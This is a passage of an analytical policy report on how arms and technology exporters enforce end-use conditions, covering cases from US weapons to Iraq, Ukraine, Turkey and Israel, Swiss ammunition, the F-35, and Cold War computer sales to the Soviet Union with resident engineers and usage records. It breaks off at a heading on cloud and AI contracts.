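German and American inspectors can find out where some weapons are and whether anyone has tampered with them, but they seldom learn how the buyer has used them. GAO concluded in 2022 that the Pentagon's monitoring programme, Golden Sentry, was not designed to identify buyers that used weapons for unauthorized purposes. It recommended that the Pentagon evaluate whether the programme gave reasonable assurance on this point. Two years later the Pentagon was still working with the State Department to arrange a study.

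An inspection can account for all the equipment a country supplied without revealing how it is used. The United States had donated armoured jeeps to help Guatemalan forces fight drug trafficking. In August 2018, jeeps of this type appeared outside the headquarters of a UN-backed anti-corruption commission as the president, whom it had investigated, announced that he would not renew its mandate. An inspector who counted the jeeps that evening might have found all of them in good condition and with the approved unit, even though anyone in the street could see what the government was doing with them.

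Misuse of a weapon is often more visible to the public than theft from a depot, because air strikes leave witnesses, photographs and sometimes fragments with legible markings. The State Department can therefore learn of many possible violations without an inspector on the spot, but it needs people to assess the reports. In 2023 it created a process for incidents in which American weapons might have harmed civilians. GAO's *Human Rights* (2025) found that the department received 617 reports between August 2023 and December 2024 but had not completed an investigation into any of those it considered credible.

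The process accepted reports only from within the US government, but the United Nations and other outside bodies had identified thousands of incidents in the war between Israel and Hamas alone. GAO recommended accepting outside reports too. The department called this impractical, and officials said they lacked the resources to handle the reports they already had. In December 2025 the department told GAO that it no longer ran the process, which no statute required. The following month it said that it still tracked civilian harm when reviewing arms transfers.

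## Withholding arms, spare parts and data to enforce conditions

Arms exporters rarely end all sales to a buyer that breaches their conditions. But they can withhold one kind of support that a modern weapon needs after delivery, such as spare parts or data, while still providing the rest.

### What a weapon in service still needs

Withholding targeting data takes effect at once, because planners need recent intelligence on terrain and air defences to route a cruise missile around them. Withholding ammunition takes effect when the buyer's stock runs out, which may take years in peacetime but only weeks in a heavy war.

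Withholding spare parts shrinks a fleet over months or years, because an air force can strip some aircraft to keep others flying. Iran received 79 American F-14 fighters before its 1979 revolution and then lost American support, but it kept some flying for about forty years with stripped, smuggled and home-made parts. Buyers that rely on the maker's technicians have less time. Militia threats led Lockheed Martin to withdraw staff from a major Iraqi F-16 base in 2021, and Everstine (2021), in *Lockheed Martin Personnel Leaving Iraqi F-16 Base Because of Militia Threats*, expected this to limit the fleet's operations. Withholding software updates usually takes the longest to have an effect. The aircraft still flies, but it may not recognize a radar that the enemy introduced after the last update.

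If a buyer feels the loss of a supply within days, it has little time to find a substitute. Withholding data also costs the supplier little and is easy to reverse, while a long embargo on parts loses the manufacturer sales.

### The missing tanks in Iraq

The United States sold Iraq 140 M1 Abrams tanks on condition that they stay with the Iraqi army. As many as nine ended up with the Popular Mobilization Forces, mostly Shia militias that fought Islamic State alongside the army, some with close ties to Iran. The Lead Inspector General (2018), who coordinates American audits of the campaign against Islamic State, noted that the militias had seized some of the tanks from Islamic State, so not all of them came from Iraq's government.

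According to DFRLab's *#PutinAtWar* (2018), most of the maintenance contractors from General Dynamics, the tank's maker, left Iraq in December 2017, after the US government decided to halt the maintenance programme until Iraq returned nine missing tanks. The army badly needed the contractors because about sixty of its 140 tanks were reportedly out of service after the battle for Mosul. By April 2018 Iraq had recovered seven of the missing tanks, and DFRLab reported that maintenance was still on hold over the other two.

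The Pentagon denied much of this. Its spokesman told Air Force Times (2018) in February that all the tanks were back with Iraqi forces and that the maintenance programme "remains active". The inspector general confirmed that the State Department had pressed Iraq and that several tanks had come back between October and December, but did not mention a suspension. Some tanks may therefore have come back before the contractors left.

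If the suspension happened as reported, it was well suited to the breach, because the United States was asking for nine identifiable tanks and Iraq could get its maintenance back by returning them. Iraq also had more at stake than this one contract. Its defence ministry had a budget of about $6 billion a year, and the Lead Inspector General's *Operation Inherent Resolve* (2018) reports that the United States had provided $2.3 billion in military financing over six years and $3.8 billion in credit over two. Iraq received its first Russian T-90 tanks in February 2018, but had ordered them before the contractors left.

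### Ukraine's long-range missiles

Ukraine publicly asked for permission to fire Western missiles at targets inside Russia and, for long periods, held back when Washington refused. In September 2024 the Pentagon attributed its limits to small stocks of ATACMS, an American missile with a range of nearly 200 miles, and to the risk of escalation, according to Euromaidan Press' *ATACMS scarcity influences US ban on Ukraine’s deep strikes inside Russia* (2024). President Biden lifted the ban that November.

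The Trump administration restored the limits without announcing it. The Pentagon set up a review that gave the defence secretary the final say on each use of these missiles inside Russia. The review had blocked ATACMS strikes there since late spring 2025, The Kyiv Independent reported, citing a *Wall Street Journal* investigation. It also covered Storm Shadow, a British missile, because it uses American targeting data. The Pentagon approved no strikes until October, when the decision passed to the top American general in Europe, according to a later *Journal* article republished by To Vima. Ukraine then hit an explosives plant in Bryansk with a Storm Shadow.

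Ukraine had almost no chance of breaking the conditions secretly, because a missile strike in Russia is reported within hours. It had few ATACMS left, and only the United States could replace them. It also needed American air defence missiles and intelligence, so it could lose much more than its supply of ATACMS.

A halt in American aid in March 2025 showed how quickly Ukraine would feel such a loss. The United States wanted to push Ukraine towards peace talks, not to enforce a condition on weapons. The halt lasted eight days and ended when Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal. US European Command later told the Pentagon's inspector general that the halt had a "tangible effect" on the fighting and disrupted later deliveries of artillery ammunition and of fuses for guided weapons, according to The Japan Times (2025). The command also thought the halt had worked against American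 aims by making the war harder to end.

American control did not extend to weapons that Ukraine built or adapted itself. On 1 June 2025, while the Pentagon was blocking ATACMS strikes, Ukraine launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near four air bases that supported Russia's nuclear forces. The Special Inspector General's *Operation Atlantic Resolve, Including U.S. Government Activities Related to Ukraine* (2025) puts the cost of each drone at $600 to $1,000 and cites an American intelligence estimate that the attack destroyed at least ten strategic bombers. The limits kept American missiles out of Russia for months but did not prevent the kind of attack that people worried about escalation might fear most.

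### The embargo on Turkey

Turkey had received American weapons for self-defence and NATO duties, but it used them when it invaded Cyprus in the summer of 1974. Congress stopped military aid and arms sales to Turkey from February 1975, over the Ford administration's objections. Most of Turkey's aircraft were American, and the shortage of parts hurt its air force, but Turkey kept its troops in Cyprus.

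That July, the House of Representatives refused to lift the embargo. Turkey responded by ending its defence agreement with the United States and taking control of American installations, though it let US forces with NATO duties stay, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Turkey (Türkiye)-U.S. Relations*. Some of these installations had monitored Soviet missile tests, and no other ally could offer the same location. Turkey also accepted Soviet economic aid and bought fighters from Italy.

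Press clippings in the Ford Library's *Turkey* file describe the Senate debate over the embargo. Mike Mansfield, the majority leader, argued that it had only antagonized the Turks and made them less willing to negotiate. Liberal Democrats replied that lifting it would reward Turkey for the invasion and for its action against the bases, and would mean giving in to pressure. Congress eased the embargo that October and repealed it in 1978 with Turkish troops still in Cyprus, where they remain.

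Congress had asked for far more than the return of nine tanks. To comply, Turkey's government would have had to give up territory it had just fought for with strong public support. Turkey could also answer the embargo by taking away something the United States needed, so each country had power over the other in Emerson's terms.

The embargo also encouraged Turkey to make its own weapons. Durmaz (2014) writes in *The U.S. Arms Embargo of 1975–1978 and Its Effects* that the country had almost no arms industry forty years earlier but exported many systems by 2014. Aselsan, its largest military electronics company, was founded in 1975. But the embargo was only one cause, since much of the industry's growth came after 1985, when the government created an agency and fund for it.

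### Swiss ammunition in German depots

Switzerland made buyers sign a declaration that they would not pass Swiss arms on without its permission. In 2022 Germany asked to send Ukraine about 12,400 rounds of Swiss-made ammunition for the Gepard, an anti-aircraft tank that Ukraine was using against drones. Switzerland refused because its law barred arms exports to countries at war. It turned down similar requests from Spain, Denmark and the Netherlands, according to Swissinfo.

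The German government complained loudly but left the ammunition where it was, even though Switzerland had not threatened to cut off anything. Germany places the same kind of condition on its own exports, so it had good reason to respect a Swiss one. It could also get ammunition without breaking its promise. In February 2023 it ordered 300,000 new rounds from the German company Rheinmetall, which set up a production line in Germany to make them.

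Swiss companies then began to lose orders abroad. Swiss arms exports fell from CHF955 million in 2022 to CHF665 million in 2024, although the 2022 total included an unusually large sale to Qatar. By April 2026 exports were back to almost CHF1 billion a year, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss to vote on exporting war materiel*, and the Swiss government says about 80 percent go to other European countries. A Swiss lawmaker, Brigitte Haeberli-Koller, was therefore exaggerating when she told parliament, in remarks ThePrint reported in December 2025, that neighbouring countries "no longer buy from us". Still, a buyer planning for a war in Europe could reasonably hesitate to depend on ammunition that it could not share with an ally.

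The Swiss parliament loosened the arms export law in December 2025, opponents forced a referendum, and on 29 November 2026 voters approved the change with 54.3 percent in favour. Switzerland can now supply any of 36 partner states even if they are at war, provided this fits its neutrality and its foreign and security policy. Buyers will no longer need Swiss consent for every transfer, although the government can still require it when those interests are at stake (Xinhua, *Swiss voters agree to ease war materiel export rules*, 2026). Direct deliveries to Ukraine remain illegal (Keaten, *Swiss voters approve easing arms export rules for Western partners*, 2026). President Guy Parmelin defended the reform, saying the arms industry could not survive on Swiss orders alone and had to make itself indispensable to Switzerland's partners. Opponents warned that more Swiss weapons would end up in war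 zones.

### Bombs for Israel

The United States has twice suspended deliveries of particular munitions to Israel because of how Israel had used them or might use them, and people still disagree about whether the suspensions changed anything. In July 1982 the Reagan administration stopped deliveries of cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets, after Israel used them in populated parts of Lebanon. Israel had agreed to limits on their use. The suspension lasted six years.

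The United States withheld cluster munitions, an especially indiscriminate weapon, from Israel for years without wrecking the alliance, but the suspension did not produce a lasting change in Israel's practice. Israel developed cluster munitions of its own, and in 2006 it fired both American and Israeli types into southern Lebanon. UN officials estimated that they contained up to four million bomblets. In January 2007 the State Department told Congress that Israel might again have broken its agreement.

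In May 2024 the Biden administration held back 1,800 bombs of 2,000 pounds and 1,700 of 500 pounds intended for Israel. It feared that Israel would use the larger ones in Rafah, where more than a million people were sheltering. Biden also threatened to withhold artillery shells if Israel launched a major assault on the city's populated areas. Israeli troops had entered the edge of Rafah by the time officials confirmed the pause.

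Administration officials thought the pressure had worked. Later that month the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, described the operation in Rafah as more targeted and limited than expected, and about a million people had left the city by early June. Some critics replied that Israel took the city anyway. Others, including Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, complained that Washington was denying an ally weapons it needed in wartime.

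The pause may have influenced how Israel attacked, but there is little sign that it affected the decision to attack. Any influence on how Israel attacked is also hard to separate from the effects of months of talks and pressure from other governments. The United States kept supplying most other arms and released the 500-pound bombs in July. President Trump released the larger bombs in January 2025, so Israel only had to wait for a change of US government. That month, Israel's defence ministry signed contracts worth about $275 million with the Israeli company Elbit to make heavy bombs and their raw materials in Israel.

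### Does military aid make governments more cooperative?

Individual cases can mislead because people remember the dramatic ones. In *US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation* (2011), Patricia Sullivan, Brock Tessman and Xiaojun Li looked for a general pattern by comparing American military aid from 1990 to 2004 with how cooperatively each recipient behaved towards the United States, using a large dataset of events between governments. If aid gives the United States leverage, countries that receive more should cooperate more.

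With a few exceptions, they found instead that higher aid was followed by less cooperation. They also checked whether Washington rewarded helpful governments and found that cooperation tended to precede cuts in aid. Their explanation is "reverse leverage", in which the United States gives most to countries it needs, and those countries know it will keep paying. Pakistan received billions of dollars after 2001 because American supply lines to Afghanistan ran through it, so a threat to stop the money was hard to believe.

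The study measures general friendliness, not whether a recipient kept a particular promise. It also looks at how much aid countries received, so it cannot show what happens when a supplier threatens to withhold parts for one type of tank. And the United States may send more aid where relations are already getting worse.

In *US Foreign Aid, Interstate Rivalry, and Incentives for Counterterrorism Cooperation* (2014), Andrew Boutton found that American aid helped against terrorism in countries without a rival state, but not in countries with one. A government facing a rival can use the aid to arm against it, and has reason to let the terrorist threat continue so that the aid keeps coming. The effect of a supplier's money or weapons therefore depends partly on what else the buyer wants them for.

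### The F-35 and the fear of a cut-off

The halt in aid to Ukraine in March 2025 alarmed other buyers of American weapons, especially of the F-35 fighter. Some feared that the aircraft contained a "kill switch" that would let Washington disable it remotely. The Pentagon's F-35 office denied this. Marinero (2026) argues in *The F-35's Software Dependencies* that Washington would not need a kill switch, because it manages the software and data that the aircraft depends on. Most foreign F-35s use threat data prepared in the United States and draw on a shared pool of spare parts. Without the data and parts, the aircraft would still take off but would become harder to maintain and more vulnerable to new air defences.

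Marinero compares this with an episode in October 2026, when Ukrainian forces reported that terminals for Starshield, a military satellite service from SpaceX, had stopped working above about 160 kilometres an hour. This disrupted their fast drones. Elon Musk said that the US military controlled such limits, and later said that Ukraine had broken the terms of service. Reports disagreed about who had ordered the restriction.

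Few governments have acted on their worries about the F-35. Spain ruled it out in August 2025 in favour of European aircraft. Canada began reviewing its order for 88 jets in March 2025, and the Pentagon was still criticizing it over the review and its defence spending in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Pentagon accuses Canada of failing as a credible defence partner* (2026). But Denmark decided to buy 16 more in October 2025, even though Trump was demanding Greenland.

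European buyers have few alternatives to the F-35 if they want a stealth fighter soon. France, Germany and Spain had planned to build one together, but the project collapsed in June 2026, and Germany's options now include ordering more F-35s (Sprenger, 2026, *After FCAS demise, Germany’s options include ordering more F-35 warplanes*). The head of the German air force told Politico in July that Germany could not quickly build up its own capabilities and would keep buying American arms, according to a summary by the Russian site InoSMI. European companies make parts for the F-35 and help maintain it, but the source code, mission systems and engines remain under American control, according to China Military Online's *Purchases of US-made fighter jets highlight Europe's defense autonomy dilemma* (2026). China's military owns the site and has an interest in dividing the allies, but this description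 is broadly right.

Targeting data may be easier to replace than a fighter jet. After the *Journal* revealed the Pentagon's review of Ukrainian strikes, Arms Control Wonk's podcast *Pentagon Blocks Ukraine Strikes* concluded that allies should build their own targeting capabilities.

The United States has also withheld the F-35 itself to enforce a security condition. It removed Turkey from the programme in 2019 for buying the Russian S-400 air defence system, which might have collected information on how to detect the aircraft. Turkey kept the S-400, but on 1 December 2026 Trump said that it had agreed to give the system up in return for F-35s. Global Rift's *Trump's F-35 Offer to Türkiye Tests a NATO Red Line* (2026) cautions that the Turkish government had not confirmed a deal and that American law was still an obstacle.

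If Turkey gives up the S-400, the condition will have taken seven years to work. Meanwhile, Turkey has ordered 20 Eurofighters from Britain and flown its own stealth fighter, the Kaan. The first Kaans use American engines, which Turkey cannot import without US approval.

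## Western computers in the Soviet Union: inspection on site and spare parts

When Western governments let companies sell large computers to the Soviet Union in the 1970s, they tried to learn what the machines were doing as well as where they were. Seals and serial numbers can show that a missile is still intact in its depot, but not what a computer has calculated. The seller's engineers therefore worked on site or visited every month, and the customer had to account for the computer's running time. The seller also kept the stock of spare parts small, so that the customer would soon run short if support ended.

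### CoCom and the 1974 rules

CoCom, the committee through which Western governments coordinated export controls on communist countries, was not based on a treaty and had no power to punish a member. Its members met every week in Paris to consider requests to sell items on their embargo list, and each had a veto. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, shows that they seldom used the veto. Of 1,087 requests in 1977, CoCom approved 836 and rejected 31, and the rest were withdrawn or still pending. The United States objected in 30 of the 31 rejected cases. Computers made up 63 percent of the approved exports by value.

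The United States set its own policy on these sales in 1974, in National Security Decision Memorandum 247, which is attached to the CIA's *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976). Officials rated each computer by its processing data rate, roughly the number of bits it could handle per second. The memorandum raised the limit for a simplified procedure from 8 million to 32 million. Below the limit, a sale would go through 28 days after reaching CoCom if the customer signed a statement promising peaceful use, gave the seller free access and agreed to report any significant change. The seller's Western staff would visit every month, or every quarter for slower machines, and tell the licensing government whether the computer was still in the approved place and doing the approved work. Above the limit, officials would consider each sale separately and allow only "demonstrably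 peaceful applications".

The memorandum continued to restrict exports of the know-how and equipment for making computers. The Soviet Union could buy some machines, but it would have to come back to the West for the next ones.

Britain had already tried on-site checks. By February 1970 its largest computer maker, ICL, had an order from the Institute for High Energy Physics at Serpukhov, near Moscow, for two big 1906A computers, but no export licence, according to press cuttings in the CIA's *Inquiry from Mr. George Murphy, Joint Congressional Committee on Atomic Energy* (1971). Physicists could also have used the machines for nuclear weapons calculations. The sale eventually went ahead with safeguards at the site and became a model for later sales. ICL's managing director told a parliamentary committee that Soviet customers often insisted on ordering equipment the embargo did not permit,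 so the company was often unsure whether it had won an order.

A president could also override the rules. In October 1976 President Ford approved the sale of a Control Data computer to China with weaker safeguards than the rules required, after the secretary of state concluded that the sale served American foreign policy.

### A reservation system for Intourist

IBM wanted to sell a reservation system to Intourist, the Soviet state travel agency. It was the third large computer sale the US government considered in this period, after ones to the Kama River truck plant and the airline Aeroflot. A task force from five American agencies studied whether any safeguards could make the Intourist sale acceptable. Its report is attached to *Letter to Honorable Rogers C. B. Morton from Robert Ellsworth* (1975), in which Ellsworth, an assistant secretary of defense, told Morton, the commerce secretary,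 that he had "serious doubts" about approving the sale.

Intourist wanted to handle 11 million travellers a year by 1978 and to assign them to 500 hotels in 250 cities. IBM planned to deliver a 370/145 computer first, for training and programming, and to add a 370/158 about a year later. The 370/158 had a processing data rate of 43 million bits per second, above the limit of 32 million. The task force called this the largest American computer system yet proposed for a communist country.

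Much of the system's power would be idle at any given time, because a booking system needs enough capacity to answer travel agents quickly at the busiest hour. The second computer would produce reports and take over if the first one failed. But the two could also run separately, so somebody could use the standby machine for secret work while the booking service ran normally. The staff could even put the smaller computer on bookings and free the larger one for other work at least half the time. The task force thought observers watching from outside would have very little chance of noticing this.

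IBM's proposal also included 48 of its 3330 disk drives, which were two generations ahead of anything the Soviet Union was known to make and easy to move to another computer. The task force accepted that IBM's usual design might need all 48, but found that some files were duplicates kept for speed. It recommended starting with 24 drives and adding more when Intourist could show that it needed them. This was probably the soundest safeguard in the report, because drives that were never delivered would not need monitoring.

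The task force also looked for a way to make the computers useless for designing weapons. Weapons design depends on floating-point arithmetic, which hotel bookings don't need. This arithmetic stores each number as digits and an exponent, so it can handle very large and very small quantities together. IBM estimated that disabling it would cost about $50,000, which was affordable, but the idea had two problems.

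IBM regularly sent everyone who had a 370 improvements that required floating-point arithmetic. If Intourist's machine had lacked it, Intourist would have had to do without them, or IBM would have needed a special group to rewrite each one for a single customer. More importantly, the Soviets could have restored the arithmetic. Every 370 came with all its options already in a store of basic instructions, and the engineer who installed it activated only those the customer had chosen. To activate floating-point arithmetic, Soviet technicians would have needed a small master disc, which they could get from another IBM installation, and a slight change to the wiring.

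Slowing the arithmetic would have avoided the problem with updates, but IBM estimated that reworking the software would cost about $3 million. The task force concluded that no feasible change to the processors would prevent misuse, so the remaining safeguards had to rely on people and records.

### Resident engineers and monthly accounts

Under the proposed licence, Intourist would promise to use the computers only for civil purposes and not to pass them on without American permission. IBM's Western staff would have free access at all times. They would be stationed at Intourist for at least three years after the larger computer was installed, and longer if Intourist's own functions still used less than 75 percent of the system. After that they would visit monthly.

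Every month Intourist would also send the US embassy an account of how each processor had been used. The account would list the time spent on maintenance, software development and scheduled Intourist work, as well as idle time, and show how much of the work IBM staff had taken part in. An IBM representative would countersign it, certifying that he was present when IBM's program produced it from the computer's records. Intourist would not be allowed to modify or replace IBM's operating system without permission, since anyone who could do that might also be able to change the records.

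If the American government judged that more than 25 percent of the running time was inadequately explained, Intourist would have to provide further information, and Washington could also ask IBM to watch more closely. A computer running day and night would be on for about 720 hours a month, so up to 180 hours could be inadequately explained before this rule applied. That is enough time for a great deal of computing, although the United States could still act if it had other reasonable grounds for suspicion.

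IBM would control the use of spare parts and take back every major assembly it replaced, so that Intourist could not build a stockpile from them. After the first year, IBM would keep no more than four months' supply on site. If Intourist broke the terms or could not explain suspicious activity, the United States could order IBM to remove its staff and stop all support, including parts from IBM depots and similar computers elsewhere in the Soviet bloc. Intourist would then have had a few months before ordinary breakdowns began to threaten its bookings.

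Under a separate annex, IBM would train only six Soviet system programmers, and only when the system was nearly ready for Intourist's full use. The limit was meant to keep know-how from spreading, but it would also have left fewer people able to tamper with the operating system.

### What the records could reveal

If a military user had taken over the standby computer for long periods, the usage account would have shown the extra hours, and the resident engineers might have noticed unfamiliar programs or people. The task force concluded that its safeguards could be "reasonably effective" in deterring and detecting significant military diversion, but elsewhere in the report it said only that a substantial diversion of the standby computer would stand "some chance of being detected". It thought a more secure system was possible if the US government itself processed monitoring data from the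 computers' daily operations, but the government would have had to keep paying for it.

Such traces would not have revealed use by the KGB, the Soviet secret police. The KGB already received a daily list of foreigners entering the country, and Intourist's guides had to submit daily reports on the tourists in their care. An officer looking up an American's hotel would run the same search on the same file as a booking clerk, so the usage record would look the same. Ellsworth told the commerce secretary that KGB use was "both likely and unpreventable". Usage records from today's data centres have a similar weakness whenever permitted and forbidden work look alike.

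The task force made no recommendation on whether to approve the sale, which it considered a matter of policy. But it warned against judging each sale in isolation, and therefore advised the government to keep these installations as few and as small as possible. As an invented example, if the chance of an undetected diversion at any one site is 5 percent, an official might reasonably accept that risk for a single sale. Over 20 sites, if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one undetected diversion is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

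The quality of the inspections would also have depended on IBM, and *Study Tour* (Birnbaum and Grad, 1977) gives an idea of the conditions in which its staff worked. In December 1976, IBM's organization for Soviet trade had about 85 people, but only two of them were in Moscow, along with about ten contract workers from a Soviet government agency. Engineers who came from abroad needed a visa for each trip. According to a confidential IBM travel guide from 1974, this usually took seven to ten working days, and Intourist would assign each visitor a hotel and a car at the airport. Visiting inspectors could therefore hardly have come without Intourist knowing in advance, a problem that resident engineers would not have had.

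IBM also hoped to sell the Soviet Union more computers, including a system for the 1980 Moscow Olympics, which gave it a reason not to accuse a customer. American embassy officers who both monitor weapons and help to sell them have a similar conflict of interest. IBM did at least have to fear its own government, since knowingly violating American export law could bring large fines and up to five years in prison.

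### Which sales went ahead

The Intourist sale went ahead, at least in part. Birnbaum and Grad report that by December 1976 IBM had three systems in the Soviet Union: an older computer at the chemistry ministry, a 370/158 at the Kama River truck plant and a 370/145 at Intourist. The 370/158 that had worried the task force was not yet listed among Intourist's equipment. With only the smaller computer in place, the system was still below CoCom's normal speed limit, and nobody could yet run secret work on one machine while the other took bookings.

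These three systems were a tiny part of Soviet computing. The country had about 15,000 computers and was making 3,000 to 5,000 more each year. IBM blamed its slow sales on Soviet self-reliance, a shortage of hard currency and American licensing, which had diverted some sales to competitors. IBM could have caused serious trouble for Intourist by withdrawing its support, but not for the Soviet Union as a whole.

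In 1977 the Carter administration refused to let Control Data sell the Soviet weather service a Cyber 76, a far more powerful machine. According to *Computer Technology*, a column on the website of the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly, who opposed such sales, 309 members of Congress had asked Carter to stop this one. The column also warned that American computers were speeding up Soviet missile work. A weather computer is harder to monitor than a booking system because forecasting, like weapons calculations, needs heavy floating-point arithmetic. A record of the hours of use would have revealed little, so an inspector would have had to understand the programs themselves.

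Carter's next refusal came in July 1978, when he cancelled a Sperry Univac computer sale to the Soviet news agency Tass in retaliation for the conviction of Soviet dissidents, as reported in JTA's *Carter Takes Economic Action Against the Soviet Union*. The refusal had nothing to do with how Tass might use the computer. He reversed the decision the following April, but the contract went to a French company. West German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that they found such changes bewildering. Such reversals gave Soviet customers another reason to buy elsewhere.

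### The foundry at Kama River

The Kama River plant, about 550 miles east of Moscow, was the largest truck factory in the world. The Soviet Union spent nearly $1.3 billion on Western equipment and engineering for it, about $500 million of it with American companies, according to the CIA's *Truck Production at the Soviet Kama River Plant* (1985). An IBM computer controlled the foundry.

The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and within days the CIA told the US Commerce Department that the invading forces were using Kama River trucks. But Farnsworth (1980) reported in *Soviet Is Using Trucks U.S. Technology Built in Afghan Operations* that the agreement under which the United States had helped with the plant did not restrict use of the trucks. As with the jeeps in Guatemala, an inspector at the foundry could have truthfully reported that nothing was wrong with the equipment.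 The CIA later estimated that the plant had delivered 45,000 to 65,000 trucks to the Soviet armed forces by the end of 1984, roughly a tenth of its output.

The Commerce Department was considering revoking two licences for computer spare parts for the plant. In January 1980 President Carter suspended all licences of this type for the Soviet Union, and in 1981 the United States stopped every shipment of equipment and parts for Kama River. These measures were a real test of the threat behind the computer safeguards, although the United States was punishing an invasion, not a breach of the computer's terms.

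The embargo delayed some production but had little effect on the foundry's computer. The CIA found that parts for the IBM 370 were readily available from Western Europe, and the plant could also strip unused imported computers for parts. It bought parts for its blasting machines from European companies too. When the United States barred an American company from selling the Soviet Union a second engine assembly line, Fiat supplied one. The four-month limit on spares at Intourist would have had the same weakness. It controlled what IBM kept at the site, but a popular computer had many other owners and dealers, and the United States could not stop them all from selling parts.

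Knowledge was even harder to withdraw. When Carter suspended the licences of an American company that had been teaching the Soviet Union to make protective coatings for engine parts, the company had already handed over all the technical data, according to GAO's *Details of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983).

No confirmed military diversion of the Intourist or Kama River computers seems to have become public. IBM told the Multinational Monitor (1982) that it knew of none of its computers in the Warsaw Pact's air defence system. This is weak evidence that the safeguards worked, because a successful diversion would also have stayed secret and the Soviet military had other ways to get computers.

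### Copying and smuggling

In 1967 the Soviet government decided to rely on importing and copying Western computers. This diverted money and staff from original Soviet designs to reverse-engineering (Cappiello 2010, *Minding the Gap*). The result was the Ryad series, which could run programs written for IBM's 360, the predecessor of the 370. Birnbaum and Grad report that by late 1976 the smaller Ryad models were working well, but the larger ones had serious problems and the disk drives were very poor.

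A Soviet copy of a Western computer needed no American licence or resident engineer, but it appeared years after the original, and its makers had to wait for the next foreign model before they could advance. Cappiello argues that the decision to copy made Soviet progress in computing depend on the West and widened the gap that export controls were meant to preserve. A former Soviet deputy minister for the industry later said that "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one". Copying reduced suppliers' leverage by protecting the Soviet Union against losing support for its older computers, but it did much less to replace the newest ones.

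Smuggling helped fill that gap. Front companies, most often registered in Austria, bought machines legally from IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Siemens and sent them on to the Soviet Union, according to The Insider. In one case, Swedish customs officers at Helsingborg seized 100 tons of equipment that had travelled through South Africa. American intelligence described this effort in *Soviet Acquisition of Western Technology* (1982) as a national programme approved at the highest levels of the Soviet party and government.

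The United States had few people looking for such shipments. In the 1975 fiscal year, three Commerce Department employees reviewed 2,324 intelligence reports. Of the department's 51 investigations, 18 involved computers and related equipment, and 46 concerned strategic goods that went to communist countries, worth about $9.5 million in total. More than half the cases began with a tip from business, and nearly 80 percent revealed illegal activity in Western Europe. In December 1976 a White House official, William Gorog, complained to the director of the CIA that the government discovered covert purchases largely as a by-product of other intelligence work. Washington therefore had no systematic way to find a computer that had arrived without a licence, even while it was planning to have IBM account for every hour at Intourist.

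Monitoring could also fail because officials did not know what to look for. In 1970 the Commerce Department licensed the export of five systems for finding oil. They contained array processors, which speed up the analysis of long series of measurements and can also help detect submarines. GAO found that nobody reviewing the licences had recognized this, although it had been widely reported since 1968. In another case, American officials suspected that equipment for making computer chips had reached Poland through a Western company without permission. When an American team toured Polish factories, its hosts kept it away from much of the equipment because, a senior Polish official explained, Poland had acquired some of it illegally.

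By 1990 most Soviet acquisitions came through diversion or through legal purchases in countries outside CoCom, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991). The Soviet Union was still at least five to ten years behind the West in most key technologies. CoCom's supply controls probably contributed to this lag, as did the failings of Soviet industry, but inspecting a few licensed computers can have contributed little.

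### Supercomputers

The speed limits had to keep rising as ordinary computers improved. CoCom's rules of January 1985 let member governments license some slower machines without first consulting the others, but required unanimous consent for machines above 48 million bits per second. Mann (1985), in *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*, found that American officials disagreed about what some of the new rules meant. The Commerce Department planned to check shipping reports to see whether allies were interpreting the rules more leniently.

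Supercomputers, the fastest machines of the time, were easier to control because only the United States and Japan made them. The two governments agreed to sell them abroad only on condition that nobody from a communist country could use them. This rule was easier to enforce than the one at Intourist, because staff at a computer centre could check a passport much more easily than they could work out what a program was for. The rule also kept out scientists whose research was harmless.

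The United States had no such rule at home. Of the 109 American-made supercomputers outside the Defense Department, 65 were in the country, and scientists from communist countries had already spent hundreds of hours on them. In the State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), officials considered three options for universities and private companies. They could ban these scientists through the visa process, ban them with some exceptions, or let them run approved programs while each centre's managers monitored the work.

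Officials broadly agreed that a visiting scientist was unlikely to do military work on a supercomputer if he had reason to think somebody was monitoring it. But they expected the managers to dislike making and enforcing decisions about access, and thought diversion would be more likely than under a ban. The National Science Foundation also warned that there were too many remote terminals to secure. Allowing monitored access at home would also have made it impossible to keep insisting on a full ban abroad. At the meeting, they settled on a ban as the starting point for talks with universities and postponed the final decision.

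The United States feared that India, though not a communist country, would use a supercomputer for nuclear weapons or missiles. In 1987, after long negotiations, it agreed to sell India a Cray X-MP/14 for forecasting the monsoon. This was a smaller model than India had wanted, and came with controls on who could use it and for what. India accepted the terms, but they gave it one more reason to develop a substitute, as the embargo had given Turkey one more reason to develop its own arms industry. In 1988 the Indian government founded a centre to develop supercomputers, which produced its first, the PARAM 8000, in 1991.

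After the Cold War, American officials relied more on visits after delivery. Congress required the Commerce Department to visit every high-performance computer exported since November 1997 to countries that raised military or proliferation concerns. The department had checked 104 of the 390 computers covered by a 1999 audit (GAO's *Export Controls*). GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a later audit with the same title, explained that the visits could confirm where a computer was but, as usually conducted, did not verify what it was doing. The visits involved neither the resident engineers nor the monthly usage accounts planned for Intourist.

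China agreed to an arrangement for such visits in June 1998. The Commerce Department did not visit computers that had arrived there earlier, because it believed asking would be futile. In the title of another report, in 2004, GAO still said that checks after shipment provided only "limited assurance" that buyers were using goods properly.

The American government could punish the seller more easily than the buyer. In July 1998 a judge fined an IBM subsidiary $8.5 million for exporting computers to Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, according to BIS's *IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd. Fined $8.5 Million for Illegal Exports*. The fine gave other exporters a strong reason to find out who their customers were, but the laboratory had already received the computers.

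Meanwhile, the government kept relaxing its controls, arguing that computers at the old limits had become too common to control. GAO objected that officials were relying on manufacturers' statements about upcoming mass production rather than actual sales. It also found that the government had never clearly explained which military uses it was trying to prevent at each level of performance, a question that also applies to today's limits on chip exports.

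## Cloud and AI contracts: enforcing terms of use

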